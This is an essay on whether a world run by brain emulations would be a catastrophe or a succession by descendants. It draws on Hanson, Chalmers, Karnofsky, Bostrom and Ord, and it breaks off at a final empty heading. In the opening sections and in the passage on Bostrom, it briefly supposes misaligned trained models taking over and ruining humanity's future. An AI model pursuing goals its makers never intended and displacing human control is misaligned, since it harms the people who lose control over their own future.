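# Would a World Run by Human Emulations Be a Catastrophe or a Succession by Descendants?

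## Emulations, trained models and the power of numbers

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for reproducing a particular person's brain in software. Scientists would scan the brain finely enough to record how its cells connect and behave, then run a model of it on a computer. An accurate enough model would think and act as that person would. Writers also call an emulation an upload, an em or a digital person. Nobody has emulated a human brain. People have discussed the idea for decades, largely because software is easy to copy and speed up, and no society has ever contained people who could be copied or sped up.

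In two imagined futures, billions of digital workers live in data centres, think many times faster than any brain, do nearly all the paid work and hold most of the power, while a minority of biological humans lives on at the margin. In the first, the workers are emulations, and every one of them remembers a childhood. In the second, they are trained models, AI systems whose abilities and motives come from training on data and feedback, and their goals have turned out to be ones that people never wanted. Some writers call the first future a succession, meaning that the world has passed to later beings who count as continuing humanity. Few would say the same of the second, which is usually considered a disaster and called a replacement, meaning that the world has passed to beings who do not continue humanity.

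A world run by emulations and one run by trained models could match exactly in population, output, speed of thought and command of the armies. The different verdicts on them must therefore rest on what the workers are or what they want.

### Where the motives come from

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) compares making an emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine without redesigning it. A programmer who knows the language of the original can translate it piece by piece without understanding how the whole program works. In a brain, the pieces are synapses, cells or small clusters of cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of piece responds to its neighbours, plus a record of every piece and connection in one real brain. They would not need a theory of memory or personality, because reproducing the pieces and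 their connections would reproduce both.

Developers build a trained model differently. They start with a network whose internal numbers are close to random, show it data, and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that its outputs score better, first against the data and later against people's ratings or automatic tests. The finished model has whatever tendencies happened to score well, rather than motives that someone wrote in or copied from a person. If those tendencies lead it to pursue goals that its makers, or people generally, did not intend and would reject, the model is misaligned.

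Trained models can still sound very human, because people wrote most of the text they learn from. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that matches the outputs in another way a simulation. For example, a language model trained on one person's diary might reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent something plausible, because the diary holds too little information to determine what the diarist's brain was like. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that it had none.

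The point about memories also applies to motives. A model can write like a kind person because kind people wrote some of its data. Several different sets of goals, including actual kindness, could produce the same sentences, so we can't tell from the sentences alone which set the model has.

An emulation, on the other hand, starts with the motives of the person scanned. If that person is greedy or cruel, the copy will be too, but people have long experience of dealing with greed and cruelty through law and custom. Some people see a safety argument in this. One reason Zanichelli and colleagues list for doing the research is the hope that AI with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* discusses the related hope that emulation could multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period.

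Both hopes depend on the quality of the copy. Hanson expected that a nearly accurate model that got something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Even a perfect copy matches its original only at the moment of copying, because the two then have different experiences and diverge.

Nobody is close to doing any of this for a person. The largest brain map so far by number of neurons covers just over 166,000 of them in a male fruit fly, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*; a human brain has about 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show individual synapses is about a cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007 per cent of the whole. Supercomputers have run networks with as many model neurons as a human brain, but the neurons were simplified and the wiring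 was a statistical estimate, so these runs mainly tested the hardware. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, though its own post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, a preprint showed that a network with a worm's wiring could also drive a digital fly's body, which makes lifelike movement weak evidence of a faithful copy. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* responded to the fly episode by calling for agreed success criteria. Stanford researchers now plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital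 twin of human* (2026) notes open doubts about its feasibility. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates three to eight years for a fly or a larval zebrafish and a few decades for a human. Hanson had written about a future in which emulations came before human-level AI, but trained models arrived first. Language models are now in everyday use, and nobody has yet emulated even a mouse.

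### From one worker to most of the economy

If a single digital worker, whether an emulation or a trained model, can do a skilled job only about as well as a good human professional, how would it or its copies come to dominate anything?

Each new human lawyer takes a couple of decades to raise and educate, but a digital lawyer can be duplicated in the time it takes to copy a file and find a computer to run it. Hanson put great weight on this. Because copies need no upbringing or professional training, an emulation population could grow as fast as factories turned out hardware, provided that someone paid for it. The scan that produces an emulation, or the training run that produces a trained model, is expensive but happens only once. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the physicist Adrian Kent finds it very plausible that scanning one brain and copying the result many times would take fewer resources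 than scanning many brains. A huge digital population might therefore be copied from very few originals.

A brain's speed is limited by its cells, while software runs as fast as its hardware allows, so anyone with better computers can get more thinking done in the same time. Hanson pointed out that early emulations would have mostly human colleagues and would manage physical processes tuned to human speeds, so being much faster than everyone else might not repay the cost of the hardware. Once digital workers dealt mainly with one another, whole communities of them could settle on a faster pace, and slower participants would then be the ones who didn't match their colleagues' speed.

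A digital worker that earns more than it costs to run leaves a surplus, which can buy hardware for another copy that also works and earns. Credit makes this quicker. In Hanson's account, a new copy could begin life owing the price of its own hardware and pay off the debt from its wages. With trained models, under present arrangements, the company that runs them receives the earnings and decides how many more to run. An emulation might have a say in whether anyone copies it, which is a large moral difference, but the growth works the same way in both cases.

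Several things could slow all this. Factories and power stations take time to build, most jobs have details that newcomers learn only by doing the work, and a thousand copies of one mind may all miss the same idea. Governments could also tax or ban copying. Hanson doubted that a ban would hold, because without a world government or strong international agreements some country would go ahead, but that is a guess about politics, and the technology doesn't guarantee it.

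The population-of-minds argument holds that minds of roughly human ability could overpower or displace humanity through numbers and speed, even if none of them were individually superhuman. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, later made a quantitative version of the argument for trained models. It doesn't require the minds to be conscious. Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* argues that digital people would be enormously productive, and would probably determine what the long-run future looks like, even if they had no experiences at all. The population-of-minds argument therefore supports a forecast about power, for both emulations and trained models, but doesn't settle whether the forecast outcome would be bad.

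### What "running the world" can mean

A forecast that digital minds will dominate may mean that they will outnumber humans, produce most economic output, hold political and military control, or be the only minds left. People often imagine these outcomes together, but some could happen without the others.

A majority of the population may have no power. Hanson worried that someone who stole one copy of an emulation could secretly run millions more as slaves. If there were enough of these slaves, they would be most of the minds on Earth but have no part in governing it. It also isn't obvious how to count them. Kent asks whether living the same life a thousand times is worth a thousand times as much as living it once. Anyone who answers no may also hesitate to count a thousand identical copies as a thousand voters.

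Digital workers would be in a stronger position if they produced most of the output, but they would not necessarily own the assets used to produce it. Biological humans could hold the land, company shares and loans, and according to Hanson's economic analysis, many of these humans would grow richer as their wages fell.

Karnofsky and Hanson disagree about political and military control. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, expects digital people to become the dominant players in both through their numbers and speed, and to decide what life is like for biological humans. He says this alongside a scenario he deliberately skewed towards optimism, in which digital people have full legal rights. Hanson saw no clear military consequences beyond the dangers of any sudden change. He likened the fear of an upload revolt to a fear that short people will rise up tonight and kill the tall ones. He argued that groups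 that live and trade together rarely do this, and that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

Hanson makes a good point about integration, but his comparison makes his case look stronger than it is. Short people don't outnumber tall people a thousand to one, and they don't think faster. A group with both advantages could gain control without a revolt, through ordinary votes and appointments, or because important decisions came too quickly for anyone else to take part. It is a separate question whether the others would suffer as a result.

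Sole survival is the extreme case, in which no biological humans remain. Killing, neglect or free choice could bring it about. Hanson thought some people would agree to become emulations even if the scan destroyed their brains, and if everyone did so, the species would end without any crime.

### What there is to lose

The losses in these futures also differ in kind. People now alive may die, lose their livelihoods or live under coercion. Humans may lose control of their collective affairs, even if they are well fed and safe. Or the long-run future may hold little or no worthwhile life when it could have held a great deal.

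Humans who retired comfortably under benevolent digital rulers would lose control and perhaps nothing else. A war that killed billions and left the survivors free to rebuild would be an appalling harm to people now alive, but might change the distant future very little. In the emulation world, loss of control is harder to judge than harm to living people or to the distant future, because it depends on whether emulations are human. If they are, humans are still in charge, though not biological ones, and otherwise humans have lost control.

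An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value that humanity's future could have had, however many people die in it. Kent reports that many people think human extinction would be far worse than the death of 99 per cent of humanity, by much more than the extra one per cent of deaths would suggest, because extinction also removes everyone who would have lived later. This judgement shows why people want a separate category for such events.

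Extinction is therefore the obvious example of an existential catastrophe, but a tyranny that never ended would also be one, even if humans survived. Karnofsky describes how a digital civilisation could become extremely stable, because its members would not age or die and resets could undo unwelcome changes. A cruel regime with those tools might last as long as its computers did. Biological humans could survive under it for a million years, but the catastrophe would be complete on the day the regime became permanent.

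If everyone freely uploads, biological humans will be extinct. But if the emulations are conscious, live well, and carry on the friendships, arguments and projects of the people they came from, then most of what the future could have held remains, and the extinction is not an existential catastrophe.

The second case depends on an assumption that may be false. Kent points out that nobody knows whether a computer running a brain's software would be conscious, or whether the emulation of a person would be that person. If emulations feel nothing, the same free and orderly migration would end all human experience, and there might be no one left for whom the future could go well or badly. Karnofsky observes in Cold Takes that emulations would still believe they were conscious, just as their originals did, so they would not notice the loss.

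## What would make an emulation a descendant

Your descendants are ordinarily your children, their children and so on. Nobody gives birth to an emulation, and it has no genes, so anyone who calls emulations our descendants is stretching the word and has to justify doing so. Several criteria could justify it, and they are easy to confuse because an accurate copy of a healthy person would meet nearly all of them. Only more unusual cases make the differences between them clear.

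### Five tests and six cases

A digital mind passes the most literal test of descent, causal copying, if someone made it by copying a particular human brain. It passes a psychology test if it works in roughly the human way, with human kinds of memory, emotion and attachment, whatever its origin, and a values test if it cares about what its predecessors cared about. To pass a test of moral status, it must matter for its own sake, so that its welfare or rights count. Many people think this requires consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be that mind. It passes an acceptance test if the people handing over the world recognise it as their own.

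Here are six possible descendants. A laboratory scans you and runs a faithful copy. A firm scans one good lawyer and runs a billion copies of her. An employer edits an emulation so that it loves work above everything and rarely misses its friends. Another copy of you is accurate in every measurable respect but has no conscious experience, so it winces and complains without feeling pain. A company trains a language model on human writing. A couple have an ordinary child, who grows up to reject their religion, their politics and most of what they lived for.

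| Case | Copied from a brain | Human psychology | Inherited values | Moral status | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful copy of you | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Yes, if emulations can be conscious | By some people |
| A billion copies of one lawyer | Yes | Yes, but only one person's | One person's | As above, for each copy | Doubtful |
| Emulation edited to love work | Yes, then altered | In part | In part | As above | By the employer, at least |
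| Faithful copy without experience | Yes | In everything except experience | Yes, in how it acts | Probably not | Probably, by mistake |
| Model trained on human writing | No | In its output; otherwise unclear | Depends on the training | Unknown | Possible |
| Child who rejects its parents' values | No | Yes | Mostly not | Yes | Parents may refuse |

The child is included as a control. A couple's own child is clearly their descendant, so a test that the child fails can't be a requirement for being a descendant. The child fails the copying test, mostly fails the values test, and may also fail the acceptance test.

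Of the criteria in the table, being copied from a human brain separates emulations from trained models most cleanly, since every emulation meets it and no ordinary language model does. But it also excludes every human ever born, because parents pass on genes and an upbringing, not a copy of a brain. We could widen the criterion to include any mind that humans caused to exist. That would include children, but also trained models, because people built them and wrote their data (Hanson has since extended the word "descendant" to other kinds of AI). Or we could accept only birth and brain copying. We would then need a reason to exclude training, and the obvious one is that birth and copying both produce a mind that works like a human's. In that case the real criterion is human-like psychology, and copying is only good evidence that a mind meets it.

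Text could also be part of the causal path from a brain to its copy. In *Mind Uploading*, a philosophical analysis of whether people could survive as software, Chalmers (2014) describes "reconstructive uploading", in which a very capable AI rebuilds a dead person from writings, recordings, genetic material, medical scans and other people's testimony. He thinks rich enough records could, in principle, let the AI get close to the workings of the original brain. The result would still be a copy of one person, unlike a language model, which reproduces nobody in particular.

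The psychology test correctly counts a child as a descendant, and it is the best candidate for what people mean when they call emulations descendants and trained models strangers. But a mind can meet the test to a greater or lesser degree. Each edit to the work-loving emulation takes it a little further from its original, and nobody can say which edit would stop it from being a descendant. The test also doesn't exclude a mind just for being artificial. Engineers might one day design a mind with human emotions and attachments without copying anyone, and Karnofsky's phrase "digital people" includes beings that weren't copied from a brain.

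The lawyers raise a different problem. Each copy is as human as the woman who was scanned, but all billion start with the same temperament and the same childhood, even if some later develop different interests. If variety is part of humanity, a world of these lawyers has lost something, and examining a single lawyer wouldn't reveal the loss.

Most parents know that the values test is too strict. Nearly every generation has dropped beliefs that its ancestors would have died for, and we still see this as ordinary history, not replacement. A defender could say that the rebellious child keeps a deeper layer of values, such as grief at a death, dislike of pain, a wish for company and some readiness to listen to an argument. That seems right, but the deeper layer is mostly human psychology again. Surprisingly, a trained model that really did share its makers' values would pass the test more easily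 than the child, while the edited emulation, though made from a human brain scan, would fail in the respects that the employer changed. Emulations and trained models could therefore each pass or fail, depending on whether they share our values.

Moral status does not depend on ancestry. A dog has it, and a conscious alien would too, though neither is our descendant. It belongs on the list because an emulation without experience could count as a descendant by every other measure and still not be worth leaving the world to.

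Acceptance is the weakest test of descent, since a disowned son is still a son. People can also accept too readily. Chalmers predicts that once friends and relatives have replaced parts of their brains with circuits and still behave normally, few people will seriously doubt that they are conscious. But people would be just as convinced if they were not conscious. A trained model that was good at winning affection might also be accepted. And the people handing over control may disagree, since some, like the economist Bryan Caplan, deny that emulations would be people at all. Their agreement still matters a great deal to whether a handover is fair.

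### Surviving an upload and continuing humanity

People considering a brain scan are likely to ask whether the emulation would be them before they ask whether it would be a descendant. Chalmers uses a thought experiment to separate this question of identity from the question of consciousness. If you had a twin who was identical to you down to the molecule, with the same kinds of experience, and someone killed you but spared the twin, you would be dead. So having the same organisation as you is not enough to make someone you, even if it is enough to make them conscious.

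Chalmers then gives an argument on each side. The pessimistic one starts with a scan that leaves Dave unharmed. He walks out of the laboratory, and a digital Dave wakes up inside it. We would naturally say that the man who walked out is Dave, who keeps his house and friends, and that the digital Dave is a copy. But if the digital Dave isn't Dave while the man is alive, it is hard to see how destroying the man's body could turn the copy into Dave. On this argument, a scan that destroys the brain therefore kills the patient.

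The optimistic argument starts with surgeons who replace one per cent of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does exactly the same job. No single month looks like the month in which he dies, so after a hundred months the wholly artificial Dave is still Dave. The surgeons could also work faster, finishing in hours, minutes or even seconds. If Dave survives all of these, he should also survive an instant replacement, which is what a destructive scan amounts to.

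The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks the optimist should treat the harmless scan as fission, in which Dave survives as both men although he is strictly identical to neither. The pessimist should answer that the intermediate stages matter, much as a ship renewed plank by plank stays the same ship, while a replica built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is reasonably confident only that gradual replacement is a form of survival.

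Philosophers as a group are more pessimistic. The 2020 PhilPapers survey went to 7,685 professional philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. Only some of them received the question on uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, and about a thousand answered. Of those, 54.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards "death", 27.5 per cent chose "survival", and 18.4 per cent gave another answer. Everyone received a related question about a teletransporter that destroys your body and rebuilds it from new matter. The split there was much closer, with 40.1 per cent for death and 35.2 per cent for survival. The difference suggests that replacing a brain with software worries some philosophers more than rebuilding a body from new atoms.

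These answers seem to depend on what people believe about identity in general. Chalmers reports figures from the 2009 round, which had 931 respondents and asked about the teletransporter but not about uploading. Philosophers who thought a person persists through psychological continuity favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22, while those who thought a person persists as a living organism favoured death by 70 to 12.

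If the majority is right that a destructive scan kills the person scanned, scanning everyone on Earth would kill billions of people, many of them badly misled about what they were agreeing to. But humanity wouldn't necessarily have ended. Everyone alive in 1850 is dead, and humanity went on because other people took their places. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on what the word means in debates about extinction, compares humanity to a forest, which lasts as long as new trees replace the ones that die. An emulation that isn't you could be a new member of humanity, as your daughter is.

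Conversely, Finneron-Burns thinks humanity can be over while some people are still alive. Her example is a disaster that leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population.

A person could therefore refuse on principle to enter the scanner and still regard a civilisation of emulations as a continuation of humanity. Karnofsky is similarly relaxed in Cold Takes, where he answers "Sort of" to whether a digital copy would be him and comments that it doesn't much matter to a forecast about society. Separating survival from descent also removes the argument that trained models can't be our descendants because nobody lives on as a language model. People don't live on as their children either, so if trained models are not our descendants, there must be another reason.

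### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Whether emulations would be conscious matters more to the continuation of humanity than whether any of them would be you. The best-known argument that they would be conscious is in an earlier paper by Chalmers, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). It also uses gradual replacement, this time to work out what would happen to experience.

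The argument assumes that an artificial part could take in the same signals as a neuron and send out the same signals at the same moments. If structures inside neurons, or other kinds of cells, affect the result, the artificial parts must reproduce their effects too. Chalmers concedes that this might be impossible. If no computer can calculate some process in the brain, no program can replace that process, and the argument's starting assumption is false.

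Next, surgeons swap the parts one by one until the patient's brain is entirely artificial. Because each new part affects its neighbours exactly as the old one did, the brain sends the same commands to the muscles as it would have without the surgery. The patient talks and behaves as before, and if someone asks whether she is conscious, she says yes.

Her experience must have disappeared suddenly, faded, or stayed. If it disappeared suddenly, a single replacement ended a full mental life. Chalmers asks us to divide that replacement into ten smaller ones. Either her experience fades over the ten, or one of them ends it and we divide that one in turn. Eventually, anyone who defends sudden loss has to say that a whole mind depended on one tiny component, which is very hard to believe.

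If the patient's experience faded, at some stage she would be conscious but would have lost much of it. She might see only in black and white, yet still sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, praise the sunset and sincerely insist that nothing had changed, because her brain would send all the signals it would have sent anyway. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious and otherwise clear-headed person could be so wrong about her own experience. The remaining option is that her experience stayed, and if it stayed to the end, an artificial brain with the right organisation is conscious.

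The last step goes from artificial parts in a skull to a program on a computer. One objection is that a simulated brain might not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers replies that wetness depends on what a thing is made of, while some other properties depend only on how its parts affect one another. Being a computer is a property of the second kind, and a simulated computer really does compute. If the replacement argument works, consciousness also depends only on how the parts affect one another.

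Karnofsky gives a shorter version of this argument in Cold Takes. He imagines having his neurons replaced with digital ones that send identical signals. If he noticed his thoughts growing dimmer, he might say so. But identical signals produce identical behaviour, so he can't say so, and therefore he hasn't noticed. Someone then removes the digital neurons from his head and feeds them the same inputs, and the result is an emulation that has never noticed a loss. Karnofsky also asks what grounds he could have for calling such a copy mistaken about being conscious, since it would have reasoned exactly as he does from the same facts.

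A biological theorist objects to the first assumption, because neurons do more than pass signals. They also burn fuel, repair themselves and keep their chemistry in balance, and experience may depend on that activity. If it does, a chip that reproduced only the signals would leave out what matters, and calling it equivalent to the neuron would assume what the argument is supposed to prove. Examples with absurd materials strengthen the objection. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* cites two famous ones, a mind made of beer cans and string and another made of a crowd of people with walkie-talkies. *The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, an online critique of Chalmers on biological grounds, mentions a network of water pipes. In theory, each could have the same organisation as a brain. If it seems ridiculous that the pipes feel anything, then experience must require more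 than the right organisation.

The reply depends on whether a neuron's chemistry affects the signals it sends. If it does, the artificial part has to reproduce that effect, as the argument already requires. If it doesn't, removing the chemistry could strip a person of all experience without changing anything she says about it. A commenter in an online discussion of Mogensen's paper, *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, similarly argues that a brain and its simulation would form the same beliefs about their experiences for the same structural reasons, so it would be surprising if those beliefs were true of only one of them.

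This reply seems to give good reason to treat a faithful emulation as probably conscious, but not proof. The patient's reports come from her signals, and the set-up guarantees that her signals never change, so she would report vivid experience whether or not she had any. Her failure to notice a loss is therefore no evidence that there was none. This weakens Karnofsky's version more, because it relies so heavily on her not noticing. Chalmers adds the premise that a conscious and rational being couldn't be so badly wrong about its own experience. That is plausible, but we have only tested it on people with living brains. Mogensen thinks this is arguably the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't depend on the material, but he still thinks it can be resisted.

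Surveys don't settle the matter either. Karnofsky cites a PhilPapers figure of 56.5 per cent for physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, and expects the vast majority of physicalists to agree that a detailed enough simulation of a person would be conscious. In the 2020 survey, 51.9 per cent of the 1,732 philosophers who answered that question accepted or leaned towards physicalism, 32.1 per cent rejected it and 15.9 per cent gave another answer. But physicalism is a poor guide to what people think about emulations. A physicalist may hold that experience is the activity of a particular kind of brain tissue, in which case software has no experience. Chalmers isn't a physicalist, yet he expects uploads to be conscious. Functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on causal organisation, bears most directly on emulations, and only 33 per cent of those who answered a separate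 question on consciousness chose it. Asked which groups have some conscious members, 39.2 per cent of respondents included future AI systems and 26.8 per cent ruled them out.

The replacement argument gives much weaker support for consciousness in trained models. No series of small swaps leads from anyone's brain to a language model, because the model's parts don't correspond to the parts of any brain. An emulation's claim to be conscious would also have the same causes as the original person's claim, while a language model may say it is conscious because its training data contains many people saying so. These differences give us more evidence that an emulation is conscious, but they don't show that a language model feels nothing. If functionalism is true, a trained model with the right organisation would be conscious too, and if only living tissue can be conscious, neither the emulation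 nor the model is conscious.

### How writers on extinction defined humanity

Some people who study existential risk define the humanity they want to save very broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he thought the biological species isn't what we have reason to value. He wrote that it need not be a catastrophe if people changed themselves so much that they no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens*.

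Emulations count as "humanity" under Bostrom's definition, but so does a misaligned AI, which would be intelligent and would come from Earth. If such an AI took over, "humanity" in this sense would still exist, but the AI would have ruined its future. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers this outcome because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development, as well as extinction.

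Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. He adds that if we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", the term "humanity" should include them.

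Ord's condition requires that the new beings be moral agents, able to consider what would be best and act on it, and that we gave rise to them. The second requirement is the loose causal test that children and trained models both pass, so only moral agency distinguishes the cases. A faithful emulation of a decent person passes. A trained model that could be moved by a moral argument would also pass, even though it wasn't copied from a brain. A misaligned model might understand the argument perfectly but not care about its conclusion, in which case it hardly seems to be what Ord had in mind. The emulation edited to love work is a borderline case, and would fail if the employer had also removed its ability to question its orders. The copy without experience is a harder case, because it would weigh reasons and act on them just as you do, and Ord's remark about moral agents doesn't mention experience.

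Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity or its "descendants", partly because Bostrom's phrase would cover an intelligent species that evolved on Earth long after we died out and inherited nothing from us. That is a good reason to require some link to us, but the essay puts "descendants" in inverted commas without specifying what kind of link is enough.

Finneron-Burns thinks these definitions neglect people. If humanity is a set of abilities, such as reasoning, making art and doing science, then uploads and conscious AI could carry it on with no humans left, and it becomes hard to explain why anyone should mind. She cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who goes further and argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for them.

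Her own definition requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so it excludes emulations and trained models from humanity, however kind or happy they are. She accepts that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction. She explains why bodies matter with an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Who writes the symphonies may make no difference from the point of view of the universe, but it can matter to us that our own kind does, because of the kinship we feel.

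Kinship is a good argument for excluding a language model from our descendants, but a weaker one for excluding an emulation. If your sister had her brain scanned, and the emulation rang you on your birthday and teased you about a holiday you took when you were nine, you might feel closer to it than to most of the eight billion people who have bodies. If bodies matter because of kinship, those with bodies won't always be the ones we feel closest to.

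*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) is a long survey of technical research that might reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Critch and Krueger focused on extinction partly because it seemed easier to agree about than other catastrophes, but they left out some debates, including what counts as a human. They ask whether we should consider humanity extinct if no biological humans remain but emulations of them continue to operate, and they don't answer. They suspected that the answer would make little difference to most present-day approaches to safety, though they allowed that it could become important later.

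That was reasonable for their purpose, since a researcher trying to keep an AI system under human control has the same work to do either way. But they raised the question only about emulations and didn't ask whether humanity would be extinct if only trained models remained. Bostrom's definition implies that it would not be, and Ord's implies that it depends on the models.

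## Hanson's case that emulations would be our descendants

While Bostrom and Ord asked what the word "humanity" should cover, Hanson began by working out, in a 1994 essay, what would happen to wages, wealth and population if skilled workers could copy themselves. He thought almost everyone could do better by accepting the result than by fighting it. He first described emulations as everyone's descendants in 2016, which led to a dispute with a colleague over how bad it would be if only the emulations survived.

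### A lawyer considers a copy

Hanson assumes that emulations arrive while AI written from scratch is still well below human level. Human skills would therefore still be scarce, and most of the world's wealth would be people's ability to earn.

Hanson's example is an emulation who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She is neutral about having more people like herself around, so she thinks only about whether the copy's life would be worth living. She would keep her spouse, her job and anything else that two people can't both have. The copy would wake with her memories and training and look for work. If it could expect to earn enough for a life better than never having existed, she says yes, perhaps even if it has to start life in debt for its hardware.

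The next offer is slightly worse, because one more lawyer is looking for clients, but her reasoning is the same. She keeps accepting until pay reaches the lowest income at which she thinks life would be worth living. Suppose lawyers earn 100,000 a year and an emulation costs 10,000 a year to run (the figures are invented). Ann refuses further copies once pay drops below 80,000, Beth stops at 30,000 and Carol at 12,000. Pay keeps falling after Ann and Beth refuse, because Carol is still accepting offers, and it ends up near 12,000. There are now far more contract lawyers than before, most of them are copies of Carol, and many of the people who used to do the work have lost it. Hanson's argument requires only a few people like Carol, as long as there are too many of them to agree among themselves to keep wages high.

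The copy gets a harder life than the woman who agreed to be copied. The copy remembers her wedding but wakes up without a husband, a job or savings, and perhaps in debt. But she has the same values as the woman who made the decision, so she will probably agree, at least at first, that it was right, an assurance that parents don't have when they decide to have a child. She can't control the next round of copying, though, which may push her pay below what she was counting on.

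Emulations would then move into other trades. If none knew a job, lenders could pay for one to learn it and recover the cost from her copies, as a software company recovers the cost of writing a program. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. He also thought a large family of copies might do badly in creative work, where having the same ideas is a handicap, and well in contract law, where clients like a standard product with a known reputation.

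### How Carol's values spread

Hanson thought the copying could stop if almost no capable emulation considered another copy worth making at the going wage, or if the wage no longer covered what an emulation needs to stay productive. He conceded that few people today who would make good emulations would work for bare subsistence. Copying would therefore stop early if the mix of values in the population stayed fixed, but the mix would shift because the people with the lowest demands would make most of the copies. Carol's attitude to hard work and low pay would spread through the whole profession without anyone changing their mind.

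The same pressure acts on ordinary families, but more slowly. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. Over enough generations, such a group could outnumber everyone else, but human generations take decades and the economy changes faster. Emulations can multiply quickly enough to keep up, and a copy inherits its original's values much more reliably than a child inherits its parents'. Lenders would speed up the process further by looking for capable people with modest demands, since they are the most likely to repay.

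Copying needn't lead to the greatest possible poverty, because a lineage that copies itself recklessly runs out of money. One that is too reluctant to copy itself dwindles. Hanson expected selection to favour the lineages with the best long-run financial return, after counting what they spend on training and rest. Emulations would keep the leisure that makes them better workers and give up other leisure. They would also come to care less about some kinds of death. If a copy gambles, loses its money and can't pay for its hardware, one person might see this as dying and another as no worse than forgetting what happened at a party. Hanson expected the second view to become dominant. Children would become rare, because an adult copy can start work immediately.

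Carol's billionth copy is as good a descendant as her first by the test of causal copying. The new population seems to do worse on inherited values. Every attitude in it once belonged to some human being, but it preserves only a small and unusual part of what people used to care about. Hanson treats this narrowing of values mainly as a forecast, while Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman later treated such selection as a danger in itself.

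### Getting richer without a wage

Hanson's claim that almost everyone could gain despite a collapse in wages depends on counting all kinds of wealth. Emulations would make each worker's earning power much less valuable, but wealth also includes land, buildings, shares and loans. Hanson expected total wealth to rise because there would be so many more workers.

Suppose a household earns 40,000 a year from work and 10,000 from investments (again, invented figures), and then emulations arrive and its wages disappear. If its investment income grows fivefold, its total income is back to 50,000. If it grows twentyfold, the household has 200,000 a year and nobody in it needs a job. But neighbours who earned 50,000 from work and owned nothing now have no income, however fast the economy grows.

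Hanson acknowledged that the happy case requires people to own a share of the new economy, including the firms that lend money to emulations. Emulations would have to spend a large part of their wages repaying those loans, and the law would have to let lenders enforce them, for example by refusing credit to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted. Ordinary workers would need new financial markets where they could swap part of their future wages for shares in a fund before those wages fell. He admitted that many people wouldn't bother and would later demand a rescue. In that case, he wanted governments to tax emulations and copying and compensate the losers rather than ban the technology. He added in a footnote that this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich, if every copy counts as a person.

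Readers raised the problem of people without property when Hanson and Bryan Caplan discussed the same forecast years later. Caplan reported near-complete agreement in a post on Econlib (2011) and summed it up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that larger populations produce more knowledge and so more wealth, while Thomas Malthus expected population to grow until people earned only enough to survive. One reader pointed out that a robot could probably survive on less than a human, so a human with nothing to sell but labour couldn't compete even by working for food. Another said land rents would soar. Both objections seem right. Hanson showed there could be enough wealth for everyone to gain, but whether everyone did would depend on who owned what beforehand and on governments doing something that, by his own account, they have often failed to do.

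### Why Hanson feared delay

Hanson did see dangers in the transition. He thought that postponing it would make it more unequal and abrupt, and that keeping emulations apart from everyone else would make violence more likely.

Hanson argues that delaying emulation would make the change more sudden, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held it back. When the ban ended or some country broke it, the first emulations could run very fast and in enormous numbers. They may have gained years of experience before a second group of people is scanned. Billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then take almost every job. If emulation arrived earlier, while each copy was still expensive, other people would have time to enter the market. A sudden change also gives armies and governments less time to adjust.

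Emulation needs cheap computers, detailed brain scans and good models of brain cells. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) argues that how the transition unfolds depends on which comes last. If cheap computers come last, people can watch prices fall, and many can take part. If cell models come last, the final obstacle may disappear without warning, which would benefit the few who are ready. He therefore recommends, among other things, speeding up research on modelling brain cells.

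The point about hardware is a good one, but Hanson's argument leaves out the benefits of delay. His own remedies all need time. People have to spread their savings, somebody has to create the new financial markets, and legislatures have to decide who may copy whom. Waiting might also help scientists find out whether emulations are conscious. A pause might be worth the drawbacks that Hanson describes if people used it to do these things.

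### What if short people revolted?

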